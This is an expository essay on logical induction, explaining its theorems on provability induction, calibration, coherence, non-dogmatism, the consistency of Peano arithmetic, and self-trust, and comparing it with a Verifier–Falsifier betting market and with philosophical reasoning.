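Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, a brilliant mathematician who often stated results without proving them. Hardy, who was more rigorous, set out to verify them. After enough of Ramanujan's claims had turned out to be true, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones whose proofs were far beyond him. He didn't need a proof that Ramanujan was reliable, just as the logical inductor doesn't need a proof that the program will never output a 3.

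In their shorter account, Garrabrant and colleagues apply the result to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will halt. Still, if a fast method generates programs that all halt, a logical inductor learns to assign a high probability to each one halting, often long before it could run them. If the programs never halt, it at least learns to assign a low probability to their halting within any number of steps that a computer could calculate in advance.

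The analogy with Ramanujan slightly overstates how reliable human sources are. Provability induction requires a source that is always right, and Ramanujan made some mistakes, notably about prime numbers. If a source is right 95% of the time and nobody can quickly tell which claims are wrong, the reasoner needs a result about frequencies. It also needs one for sentences about the digits of pi, because some of them are true and others are false.

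### Why 10% is the right probability for a digit

Each digit of pi either is a 7 or isn't, so the chance that it will turn out to be a 7 can't be 10%. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues discuss a similar case in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015). Many collections of numbers follow Benford's law, under which about 30.1% of the numbers start with a 1. The powers of 3 provably do. In one extremely fast-growing list of powers of 3, the first number is 27, the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. Nobody is ever likely to know the first digit of the third number, but someone who has to estimate quickly how likely it is to be a 1 should say 30.1%.

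A probability of 30.1% is right for each entry on the list only if about 30.1% of the entries start with a 1 and no quick method can pick out entries that are more likely than the rest to start with a 1. If most of the even-numbered entries started with a 1 and hardly any of the odd-numbered ones did, 30.1% would be a bad probability for every entry. The 2015 paper gives an algorithm that learns such frequencies, but leaves open whether any method could do this and also end up with coherent probabilities, as logical inductors do.

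The corresponding theorem for logical inductors relies on a definition of "pseudorandom" that depends on the reasoner. Take a sequence of sentences that the axioms prove or refute, and let tᵢ be 1 if sentence i is a theorem and 0 if it isn't. Let a fast program give each sentence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, using the market's prices if it likes, so that the weights add up to infinity. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such choice of weights, the weighted share of true sentences

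(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

converges to p. If all the weights are 0 or 1, they simply pick out some of the sentences. The definition then requires that, whichever sentences a fast program picks, the same proportion of them is true in the long run.

When a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of sentence n on day n converges to p. Suppose the digit sentences are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, but their prices keep falling to 7 cents. A trader can buy a share whenever this happens. Because the trader is a fast program and the sequence is pseudorandom, 10% of the sentences it picks are true. Its shares cost 7 cents and are worth 10 cents on average, so its profits grow without limit. To keep its risk small, the trader never holds more than one share in total of sentences that haven't been settled. If the price were too high, a trader could profit in the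 same way by selling.

This is a principled reason for starting at 10% and not 50%, but it depends on the sentences being pseudorandom with frequency 10%, which Garrabrant and colleagues assume without proving. Even a proof that all ten numerals are equally common in pi would not be enough, because the Ackermann digits are so rare that they have no effect on the overall frequency. But nobody has to program the 10% into the reasoner. If some fast method could predict these digits, traders would use it and the prices would improve on 10%.

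### Respecting relations between open questions

A reasoner may know that exactly one of several sentences is true without being able to tell which. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, each input n gives three such sentences, one for each output. The reasoner may change the probabilities it assigns them based on many kinds of clues, such as a tendency for the output to be 2 when some other program outputs 17. It is hard to judge whether each probability is reasonable at every stage, but the three should sum to about 1.

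Suppose the axioms imply, for each n, that exactly one of the n-th sentences in several sequences is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of those sentences' prices on day n then converges to $1. If three such sentences were priced at 40, 40 and 30 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.10. It would eventually owe exactly $1 in every plausible world, leaving a profit of 10 cents. If the prices added up to less than $1, it could buy one share of each instead.

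The trader can profit without finding out which sentence is true, even if the axioms never settle either one. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences, φ and ψ. The axioms can't prove either sentence, but they do prove that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process lists "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader makes a profit of at least $5.

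The affine coherence theorem extends this to every relation that a fast program can write as a bound on a weighted sum of truth values, provided the weights don't grow without limit. If the weighted sum lies between a and b in every world consistent with the axioms, the same weighted sum of day-n prices also lies between a and b, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, if an error message from a helper program always means that the main program outputs 0, the reasoner learns to give "the main program outputs 0" at least as high a probability as "the helper gives an error message". If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, it learns to make each group's prices add up to about 3.

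Because the prices of the seven sentences have to add up to 3, many relations between sentences affect one another. When the process refutes one of the seven, the prices of the other six have to rise to make up its share of the total. If one of those six seems to imply another doubtful sentence, that counts against it. Garrabrant and colleagues regard the ability to use such relations as one of the main reasons for calling the method induction. But the relations don't show which three sentences are true, and many different sets of prices have the same total.

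### Calibration and the effect of slow answers

The theorems so far concern patterns that the reasoner should find. Another question is whether the patterns it does find are real. For example, are about 80% of the claims to which it assigns 80% probability true?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is well calibrated in a limited sense. In a sequence of sentences that the axioms prove or refute, the inductor may assign a probability near 80% to infinitely many of them on the day in question. If the proportion of these that are true converges, it converges to around 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still keeps returning to around 80%.

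Calibration is a weak test because a forecaster whose 80% predictions have come true too rarely can fix the record by giving 80% to a few statements they know are true. A second theorem, on unbiasedness, rules out biases that a fast program could detect by selecting sentences. If the program selects infinitely many sentences, with or without using the prices, the difference between their average price and the proportion that are true either converges to zero or fails to converge but keeps returning to values near zero.

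The phrase "if it converges" matters because a good reasoner's record can look very poor most of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a sequence of sentences they call "clusters". The first sentence is true if digit number Ack(1,1) of pi is even. The next ten are all true if digit number Ack(2,2) is even and all false if it is odd. The next hundred depend on digit number Ack(3,3), the next thousand on digit number Ack(4,4), and so on.

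Someone who can't predict these digits should give each of the later sentences a probability of 50%. But each new cluster contains just over 90% of all the sentences so far, so at the end of a cluster, more than 90% of them are true if the cluster is true and fewer than 10% if it is false. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the proportion of true sentences will swing between these extremes forever. A reasoner who always says 50% will look well calibrated only on the rare days when that proportion is near 50%.

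The same thing happens with real coins, for which 50% is clearly the right answer. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) considers forecasters who predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and who see each coin only after making all their predictions about it. The penalty for each prediction is the square of its error. Suppose the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads. A forecaster who always says 50% then has a total penalty of about 278 over the 1,111 predictions. A gambler who always gives heads 100% has a penalty of only 111, because the thousand correct predictions about the fourth coin outweigh the earlier mistakes.

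The gambler will fall behind again when a later coin lands tails, but a second gambler who always bets on tails will then do well. No forecaster can keep up with both gamblers all the time. Giving less weight to later predictions solves the problem for clusters of these sizes but fails if the clusters grow faster.

The 2016 paper solves this by scoring a prediction only if the forecaster made it after learning the answer to the previous scored prediction. Each coin then counts once. The gambler is wrong half the time, with an average penalty of a half, while the steady forecaster's penalty is always a quarter. The paper gives an algorithm that uses this scoring. If one of the forecasters it consults makes the best possible predictions on a sequence, the algorithm's predictions converge to them. The paper's bounds on how long this takes are "very, very weak".

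*Logical Induction* uses the same idea in two theorems. The first extends the result about pseudorandom sequences by testing only patient selections of sentences, rather than every selection a fast program could make. A patient selection can include only a limited number of sentences during any one waiting period, so it can't draw too heavily on a single huge cluster. If the digits behind "clusters" are unpredictable, half of the sentences in any patient selection are true, so the price of each new sentence converges to 50%. The reasoner therefore learns the right probabilities even though its overall record never looks right for long.

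The second theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, drops the assumption that the sentences look random. It assumes instead that a program can work out the answer to each selected sentence before the reasoner has to price the next one. The average difference between price and truth on the selected sentences then converges to zero. If the prices were persistently too low, a trader could buy each selected sentence and sell it on the day of the next one. By then the answer is quick to compute, so the price has already moved close to it. The trader bets a small, fixed fraction of its wealth each time, so it can never lose more than the dollar it started with, but its gains compound.

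Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the prices on a badly behaved sequence "might be pure guesswork" if the sequence is not pseudorandom and its answers don't arrive in time. In their slides, they draw a lesson that they describe as still under research: a gambler who wants to avoid exploitation seems to need good calibration only on bets that settle quickly enough.

### Which of these results could apply to philosophy

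The theorems place different demands on the questions and their answers.

| Result | Must the axioms settle each sentence? | Does it need a long sequence of questions? | Must answers arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provability induction | Yes, and all in the same way | Yes | No |
| Pseudorandom frequencies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exactly one of several sentences is true | No, but they must prove that exactly one is true | Yes | No |
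| Affine coherence | No, but the relation must hold in every consistent world | Yes | No |
| Calibration | Yes | Yes | No, but the guarantee is weaker if the proportion of true sentences never settles |
| Unbiasedness | Yes | Yes | No, with the same weakness |
| Unbiasedness from feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes, each before the next selected prediction |

Any one question belongs to many sequences, so the need for a long sequence is less of an obstacle than it seems. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of whether a program outputs 17 on input 32. One can compare this with whether it outputs 17 on other inputs, or whether it outputs other numbers on input 32. Philosophers vary their examples in much the same way. For example, "It is permissible to kill one person to save n others" gives a different sentence for every n.

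Axioms that settle these sentences are much harder to find. Provability induction would support trusting a philosopher's intuitions if they had a long record of being proved right, as Ramanujan's had. Some philosophical claims are about logic, and a proof can check those. But a good record in logic is evidence about intuitions in ethics only if the same ability produces both, which the theorem doesn't establish. The results on frequencies and calibration have the same problem, since they compare probabilities with answers that philosophers don't have.

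The results on logical relations are more promising. For example, at most two of these three claims can be true: every event is determined by earlier ones, nobody has free will if every event is determined, and some people have free will. A philosopher who gives each claim a probability of 80% is making a mistake, even if nobody ever settles any of them. A trader could sell the philosopher one share of each for a total of $2.40 and never owe more than $2. The theorems on logical relations cover infinite sequences of such cases. A single trio is covered by a separate result, which says that a logical inductor's probabilities are coherent in the limit. To apply either result, philosophers first have to agree that "free will" means the same thing in both claims that mention it.

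The philosopher still has to decide which claim to doubt, because probabilities of 10%, 95% and 95% satisfy the relation, and so do 90%, 20% and 90%.

The "clusters" example also suggests being careful about judging philosophers by their records. The questions of whether fish, insects and newborn babies can feel pain may all depend on a single disputed premise about consciousness. Someone who is wrong about that premise could be wrong about hundreds of questions without having reasoned badly about any of them. It would be fairer to count these as one mistake, but philosophers would then have very few independent tests of their judgment, even over a whole career.

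## The consistency of arithmetic: questions no proof will answer

A long enough computation will reveal any digit of pi, but nobody can prove from the axioms of Peano arithmetic that those axioms are consistent. If the axioms prove no falsehoods, the deductive process never lists the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" or its negation, so a share in that sentence never pays out. A logical inductor still has to give the sentence a price every day.

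Few mathematicians seriously doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Its axioms seem plainly true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and truths can't contradict one another. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory, also proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, but ZFC is the stronger system, so anyone who doubts Peano arithmetic should doubt ZFC at least as much. Confidence in the consistency of Peano arithmetic therefore comes from a priori reasoning that no proof from its own axioms will ever confirm, and we can judge logical induction by how well it handles such a case.

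### Proofs of limited length

The sentence "no proof with at most a million symbols leads from the axioms to a contradiction" is easier to settle, because there are finitely many candidate proofs and a computer could in principle check them all. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, every sentence like this is a theorem, whatever the length, so provability induction applies. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that for any computable function f, the probability on day n that no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols converges to 1. The function can grow as fast as Ackermann's, so the lengths soon exceed what any computer could actually check.

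"Logical Induction" acknowledges that learning to trust a consistent theory is unimpressive by itself, because a program that trusted every theory until someone refuted it would do equally well. But a logical inductor can also learn to distrust a theory before anyone refutes it. If a fast program lists inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to distrust the nth theory by day n, even if that theory's shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then. The inductor also learns to trust ZFC for proofs of any computable length, provided ZFC is consistent.

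By contrast, its probability that no proof of *any* length leads to a contradiction converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. This is because the axioms of Peano arithmetic also have nonstandard models, which contain extra numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these models, one of the extra numbers encodes a "proof" of a contradiction. Nobody could write this proof down, since its length isn't an ordinary number, but the axioms don't rule it out.

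A logical inductor therefore learns to expect no contradiction in proofs up to any length that a computer could calculate, but it never rules one out. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to know whether they will run into a contradiction in practice, but judging whether arithmetic is consistent requires a reason to prefer one probability to another.

### What constrains a price that nobody can test

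A trader can make money on a share that never pays out by reselling it. Suppose the price of the consistency sentence falls below 40 cents and later rises above 60 cents, again and again. A trader can buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high. It gains at least 20 cents per round and never has more than 40 cents at risk, so it exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues use this argument to prove that every sentence's price converges. (The trader in the full proof buys and sells gradually, to comply with the continuity rule.)

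Convergence rules out a reasoner who keeps changing their mind forever, such as a philosopher who is persuaded by each new article, but it allows a stubborn reasoner who settles on a bad answer, or one who makes a billion large swings in opinion before settling.

The limiting prices must also be coherent. Suppose the axioms prove that φ and ψ aren't both true, and the prices settle at 30 cents for φ, 40 cents for ψ and 80 cents for "φ or ψ". A trader can then sell a share of "φ or ψ" and buy one share each of φ and ψ, which leaves 10 cents. Once the process has listed the proof, the three holdings cancel out in every plausible world. The trader can repeat this every day, so these prices can't last. Similar trades push the price of theorems to $1 and of refuted sentences to $0. The limiting prices therefore form a probability distribution over the consistent ways of settling every sentence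 the axioms leave open.

For example, Peano arithmetic proves that if ZFC is consistent, then so is Peano arithmetic. The limiting probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent must therefore be at least as high as the limiting probability that ZFC is. The axioms also prove that at least one of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and "ZFC is inconsistent" is true, although they presumably prove neither. If the prices of shares in these two sentences stayed at 20 and 30 cents, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying both, as in the earlier example with φ and ψ, even though neither share would ever pay out.

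Beliefs that nobody can test can therefore still constrain one another, as can moral principles that can't all be true. But the constraints apply only to how the probabilities relate to one another. Assigning 5% to the consistency of Peano arithmetic and 1% to the consistency of ZFC would satisfy them.

### How much doubt must remain

Suppose the price of the consistency sentence falls towards zero. A trader with $1 can spend up to 50 cents on one share when the price drops below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1, but it ends up with an unlimited number of shares. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, some plausible worlds always make it true, and in those worlds the trader's wealth grows without limit. The limiting price must therefore be above zero. By the same argument applied to the negation, it must also be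 below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

The property also holds for whole theories, which being uncertain about each axiom separately does not guarantee. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, so a reasoner who gave each one an independent 50% chance would assign probability zero to all of them being true. A logical inductor that starts without any of these axioms still gives a positive limiting probability to all of them being true, if they are consistent. The same applies to any consistent list of axioms that a computer can generate.

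A further theorem limits how extreme the probabilities can be. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence φ, written in a code that marks where each program ends. There is a positive constant C such that, for every independent sentence φ, the limiting probability lies between

C × 2^(-κ(φ)) and 1 - C × 2^(-κ(φ)).

Garrabrant and colleagues call these the Occam bounds because they give simpler sentences more protection from extreme probabilities. But the protection is slight. If the shortest program has 100 bits, the lower bound is C divided by about 10^30, and C may also be tiny.

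The criterion doesn't narrow the probability much further, since one can build a logical inductor whose probability for an independent sentence converges to any chosen fraction between 0 and 1. To make it converge to 90% for the consistency sentence, one can add a trader to TradingFirm with full weight and no spending limit. This trader buys shares when the price is below 90 cents and sells when it is above, and the number of shares it trades each day equals the difference between the price and 90 cents, in dollars.

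MarketMaker limits TradingFirm's gain to $1 in every plausible world, and the other traders together never lose more than $2, so the extra trader can never be more than $3 ahead. If the price settled at 60 cents, the trader would buy 0.3 shares a day and gain 12 cents a day in the worlds where arithmetic is consistent, and its total gain would soon exceed $3. If the price settled above 90 cents, its gains would grow without limit in the worlds where arithmetic is inconsistent. The price therefore has to converge to 90 cents.

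The market is still a logical inductor, because the extra trader's losses are limited too. Someone 90% sure of the sentence would consider every trade it makes fair or better. Since the trader can't be more than $3 ahead if the sentence is true, it can't be more than $27 behind if the sentence is false. A loss of that size can't cancel out another trader's unlimited profits, so the usual proof still works.

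Replacing 90% with 2% produces another logical inductor, which ends up nearly sure that arithmetic is inconsistent. Both inductors learn to expect no proof of a contradiction within any computable length. No later proof will show which one is right, and the criterion doesn't favor either of them.

Two people who disagree like this could average their probabilities, but the average of two logical inductors isn't always a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample, in answer to a question from Sam Eisenstat. It appears to use sentences that are true exactly when the first inductor prices them below 50 cents on a given day. The first inductor's prices for them converge to 50 cents. Slower traders, which have time to simulate the first inductor, can't exploit the second, so its prices converge to $0 for false sentences and $1 for true ones. The average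 is then about 25 cents for each false sentence and 75 cents for each true one, and a fast trader can exploit it by selling at 25 cents and buying at 75. Unlike the consistency sentence, these sentences eventually get answers, so the example doesn't show that averaging would be a mistake for the consistency sentence.

A reasoner's doubts about consistency can also affect what it expects to believe later. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, describes an inductor instructed to set every probability to zero if it ever finds a contradiction in the axioms. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, the instruction never takes effect, and the inductor becomes certain that 1+1=2. But if the probability it assigns to consistency converges to 70%, so does its expectation of the probability it will eventually assign to 1+1=2. Garrabrant asked whether some other logical inductor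 avoids this mismatch.

### Adding axioms

One response to these doubts is to accept consistency as a new axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor can do this through ordinary conditional probability. The probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is needed because an inductor that hasn't yet learned how "and" works for these sentences might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, a ratio of 12. Even so, the sequence of conditional probabilities is itself a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ, so it has all the properties that follow from the criterion.

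A reasoner conditioned on "Peano arithmetic is consistent" becomes certain of that statement. But Peano arithmetic with the statement added as an axiom can't prove its own consistency either, so the reasoner is still uncertain whether the enlarged set of axioms is consistent.

Conditioning on "Peano arithmetic is *in*consistent" works equally well. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, adding this sentence to consistent axioms doesn't produce a contradiction. The reasoner becomes certain that a contradiction exists, but it also learns to expect none in proofs of any computable length, because Peano arithmetic still proves that there is none up to each such length. Its belief is false, but no finite search would count against it.

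One can also start without any axioms. *What are universal inductors again* describes an inductor that assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s and never learns any of the bits. To apply it to arithmetic, one lets each bit represent whether a sentence is true, then conditions on the bits for sentences that Peano arithmetic proves. Conditioning the same inductor on the theorems of ZFC or another theory turns it into an inductor for that theory.

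Conditioning makes the choice of axioms explicit and lets a reasoner work out what to believe under several sets of axioms without committing to any of them. Philosophers often do something similar when they ask what would follow from a principle they haven't accepted. But someone still has to choose the axioms, and a logical inductor can be conditioned on any consistent list of sentences that a computer can generate.

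### Why a computer can't learn every true generalization

A mathematician might object that a reasoner who has seen trillions of proofs without a contradiction should eventually become certain that there isn't one. Gaifman inductivity, one of the desiderata that logical inductors fail to meet, requires this certainty. A reasoner satisfies it by converging to certainty on every true Π₁ sentence, meaning a sentence of the form "every number passes this test", where a computer can finish the test for each number. The consistency of arithmetic is a Π₁ sentence because a computer can check whether any given number encodes a proof of a contradiction.

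A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every number x there is a number y such that x and y pass a fixed test". The twin prime conjecture, for example, states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two. In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that Gaifman inductivity has a drawback for sentences like these. MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced their paper, states that a reasoner who becomes certain of true Π₁ sentences and meets some plausible coherence conditions must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences. The paper's title indicates that the result concerns computable probabilities.

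A sentence about the reasoner's own prices shows the problem. Let D be the sentence "for every day, there is a later day on which the price of D is below 1 cent". Suppose D is false. Then there is a day N from which the price is always at least 1 cent. The statement that the price stays at or above 1 cent from day N is a true Π₁ sentence, so the reasoner becomes certain of it. Since it implies that D is false, the price of D must converge to zero by coherence. This contradicts the price staying at or above 1 cent, so D must be true. The price therefore keeps returning to below 1 cent, and its limit is at most 1 cent. The reasoner ends up at least 99% sure that a true sentence is false. The same argument works with a millionth of a cent in place of 1 cent.

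Even a cleverer program would therefore have to keep some doubt about consistency or accept worse flaws elsewhere. But the result only rules out becoming certain of every true Π₁ sentence. A reasoner can still be 99.9% sure that Peano arithmetic is consistent, or adopt its consistency as an axiom.

Gaifman's original condition is even more demanding, since it forces a coherent reasoner to be certain of every arithmetical truth. The proof by Mercier and colleagues uses the fact that a coherent reasoner who accepts Peano arithmetic is certain of the result of every finite computation. If a Π₁ sentence is true, the reasoner therefore assigns probability 1 to the first n numbers all passing the test, for every n. The condition sets the probability of the whole sentence to the limit of these probabilities, which is also 1. If the sentence is false, the probabilities drop to 0 at the first counterexample,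 so the limit is 0. The same argument covers each further layer of "for every" and "there is". Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so these probabilities can't be defined in the language of arithmetic, let alone computed.

Mercier and colleagues also show that people can adopt Gaifman's condition without noticing. If "all swans are white" means only that the first swan is white, the second is white and so on through a fixed list, the condition follows from the other laws of probability. This is a natural way to think about observations, but in arithmetic it amounts to assuming that 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers, which the axioms can't express.

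Without the condition, a computer can at least approach coherent probabilities in the limit. Mercier and colleagues construct them by going through all sentences in order, keeping each one unless it contradicts the axioms and the sentences already kept, in which case they keep its negation. Sentences they keep get probability 1 and the rest get 0. They then average several such assignments, made with different starting assumptions, to get probabilities in between.

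They prove that no simpler method will work. In particular, no program can produce estimates that approach coherent probabilities only from below, which would at least let a user say "the probability is 40% or more". (An estimate from below for a sentence's negation gives an estimate from above for the sentence, so a program that produced estimates from below for every sentence could compute the probabilities to any precision.) Statisticians also use methods that are only guaranteed to work in the limit, but they usually know roughly how fast the errors shrink, whereas Mercier and colleagues' construction gives no information about this.

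Their paper doesn't discuss logical induction, but the criticism applies to part of logical induction. For long sequences of related sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices become good by day n, well before they reach their limits. A single sentence, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, has no such guarantee. Its price could be 40 cents today and later converge to either 95 cents or 3 cents.

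Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground, perhaps with probabilities over "impossible worlds" that needn't be consistent. The plausible worlds of logical induction are similar, since many contain contradictions that the deductive process hasn't yet exposed.

### Betting on a game instead of a proof

Logical induction takes the axioms as given. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that it never explains why anyone should trust those axioms. They would like the explanation to be that formal theories "make a lot of money on the market". Conditioning doesn't answer this objection, because it shows what to believe given some axioms, not which axioms to accept.

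Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that logical induction ignores the structure of sentences, and so doesn't relate "7 has property F" to "some number has property F" as probability theory would. This seems overstated. Peano arithmetic proves that the first sentence implies the second, so the limiting probability of the second is at least as high. Logical induction does fail to satisfy Gaifman's condition, but they acknowledge that their own market can't satisfy the usual version either.

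Their alternative starts from how bets pay out. A share in "Bob will die" can pay $1 when Bob dies. A share in "Bob is immortal" can pay $1 immediately, which the owner must return if Bob dies. A share in the consistency of arithmetic could likewise pay $1 immediately, which the owner would have to return if anyone found a contradiction.

Sentences with more layers are harder to settle. For example, "there is a number at least as large as every number" is false, but checking only the numbers up to t on day t would not reveal this. Since t is at least as large as all of those numbers, the sentence would pass the check every day. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable rule for valuing shares can make the values converge to $1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and to zero for every false one.

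They propose betting on a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier, which they adapt from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. If a sentence begins with "there is a number", Verifier picks a finite set of numbers, and the game continues with the claim that at least one of them works. If it begins with "for every number", Falsifier picks the set, and the game continues with the claim that all of them work. Eventually only a computation remains, and Verifier wins $1 if the result is true, while Falsifier wins $1 if it is false. The price of a sentence is what traders will pay to play as Verifier.

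In the game for the twin prime conjecture, Falsifier might name the number one million, and Verifier would have to find a larger pair of twin primes. If the conjecture is true, Verifier can always win by searching long enough, even if no accepted axioms prove it. In the game for consistency, Falsifier has to produce a proof of a contradiction, so if none exists, Verifier wins without doing anything.

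Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state a theorem that the price converges to $1 whenever Verifier has a computable winning strategy. They argue that if it didn't, a trader could keep buying cheap shares and winning the games. The theorem would make the price of the consistency of Peano arithmetic converge to $1 in their market, which cannot happen in any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic.

The theorem seems too strong, at least if a computer can calculate the market's prices. The sentence D, now about the prices in this market, shows why. If D is true, Verifier can win by waiting for Falsifier to name a day and then searching for a later one with a price below 1 cent. D's price should then converge to $1, which would make D false. If D is false, Falsifier can win by naming a late enough day, so D's price should converge to zero, which would make D true.

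The gap in the proof is probably that it doesn't account for stalling. The rules let players pass while they work out their moves, so a player who is bound to lose can pass forever, and the opponent never collects. A deadline would prevent this, but any computable deadline would be too short for some winning strategies.

Even if someone repairs the theorem, traders in the market no longer have a reason to bet according to how likely they think a sentence is to be true, because a true sentence is worth little to a player who can't compute the winning moves. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this to constructivism, the view that a mathematical claim is true only if someone could in principle construct what it describes. They also note that their theorem doesn't apply to a sentence if neither player has a computable winning strategy.

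Some of these sentences are ordinary theorems, such as "for every program, there is a number t such that the program halts within t steps or never halts". Peano arithmetic proves this, since t can be the number of steps the program takes if it halts, and zero if it doesn't. But a Verifier who could always compute a suitable t could solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns the sentence a probability that approaches 1, whereas the game guarantees nothing about its price.

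The proposal does offer a way to compare sets of axioms. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest measuring a theory's strength by the most money a trader could earn by following it, under modified rules that let one player take back moves. Trust in a set of axioms would then have to be based on the computations it gets right.

This still relies on every game ending in something that a computer or an observer can check. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave open how to bet on claims that nobody can ever check directly, such as "Bob committed the crime". They suggest that these claims are meaningful because they correlate with claims people can check, such as whether evidence of Bob's wrongdoing will turn up. Anyone designing a market for them would first have to decide which unobservable claims are worth including, and then how to settle bets on them.

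## Trust in one's later conclusions, and proofs chosen by an adversary

A reasoner that will never get an answer from outside can still ask what it would conclude after more thought. A philosopher who expects to abandon a view on further reflection already has a reason to doubt it. A logical inductor can treat the question of what it will later conclude like any other, because arithmetic can describe the program that computes its prices. Running that program settles what a given price will be, even if the price is for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

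### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Let ψ be the sentence "today's price of φ is above 70 cents". The inductor can't check ψ by running its own program, because the program has to set the prices of φ and ψ at the same time. But traders can respond to both prices, so if φ costs 80 cents and ψ costs only 50, a trader can buy ψ and wait for the deductive process to list it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor therefore learns what it believes. Suppose a fast program generates a sentence and a lower and upper bound for each day. The inductor's probability that the sentence's price that day is between the bounds approaches 1 when it is and 0 when it is outside them. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a particular sentence on a particular day, when the inductor may not yet have learned how ψ relates to φ. It also excludes prices within a small margin of a bound,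 although this margin can shrink to zero over time. The margin is necessary because traders' orders vary continuously with prices.

Paradoxical sentences, such as the earlier χ, have prices inside that margin. Suppose that for each day there is a sentence that is true if and only if its own price that day is below 80 cents. If the prices stayed around 75 cents, all of these sentences would be true, and if they stayed around 85 cents, all would be false, so traders could profit in either case. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge to 80 cents. The proportion of true sentences keeps returning to around 80%, so the price must often be slightly below 80 cents and sometimes at or slightly above it. No fast program can pick out a series of days on which the prices are biased.

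"Logical Induction" compares this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think the following claim is: "At 10 am tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability is too high for it to be true, and if you become confident that it is false, your probability is low enough to make it true. The stable response is a probability so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%. A logical inductor likewise knows roughly what its price for such a claim is, but not which side of the threshold the price is on.

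### Expecting one's later beliefs

People who update by Bayes' theorem can't expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 30% chance that tomorrow's evidence will make her 90% sure that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, and a 70% chance that it will leave her 20% sure. Her probability today should then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. A logical inductor has a similar property, although its beliefs can change just because it has had longer to compute.

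To state this, Garrabrant and colleagues first define what an inductor expects a number to be. Imagine 100 tickets worth one cent each. One pays if the later price of φ is above 0 cents, the next pays if it is above 1 cent, and so on up to 99 cents. If the later price turns out to be 73 cents, exactly 73 tickets pay. The total cost of the tickets today is therefore a reasonable measure of the later price that the inductor expects. On day n, the definition uses n tickets worth 1/n dollars each, so for any quantity X between 0 and 1, the expectation is

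Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n-1)/n")].

This is always between 0 and 1, even if the inductor hasn't yet worked out that X has only one value.

Now suppose φ costs 40 cents today, but the tickets on its later price cost 60 cents in total. A trader can buy a share of φ and sell the tickets, which leaves 20 cents. On the later day, it sells the share for whatever φ then costs, which is exactly what it owes on the tickets. It keeps the 20 cents whether or not φ is true, and even if nobody ever finds out. The price of each day's sentence must therefore approach the price that the inductor expects it to have later. The later day can be tomorrow or 2ⁿ days away, provided a program can work out the date in time. (The theorem doesn't cover the limiting price. That is why the inductor in Garrabrant's earlier example could be certain that 1+1=2 while expecting a limit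 of only 70%.)

This property leaves open whether the inductor thinks its later beliefs will be any more accurate. A further theorem, on self-trust, says roughly that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

For example, if the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of φ, it gives φ a probability of at least 95% on that supposition, even if it now considers φ unlikely.

A trader can enforce this too. Suppose the inductor gives a 20% chance to "φ will later cost more than 90 cents", but only 10% to "φ is true and will later cost more than 90 cents". A trader buys one share of the combined sentence for 10 cents and sells nine tenths of a share of the first sentence for 18 cents, which leaves 8 cents. If φ later costs 90 cents or less, both sentences are false and the trader owes nothing. If φ costs more, the trader sells a share of φ for over 90 cents, which covers the 90 cents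 it owes on the first sentence. The trader's share of the combined sentence covers any payment on φ.

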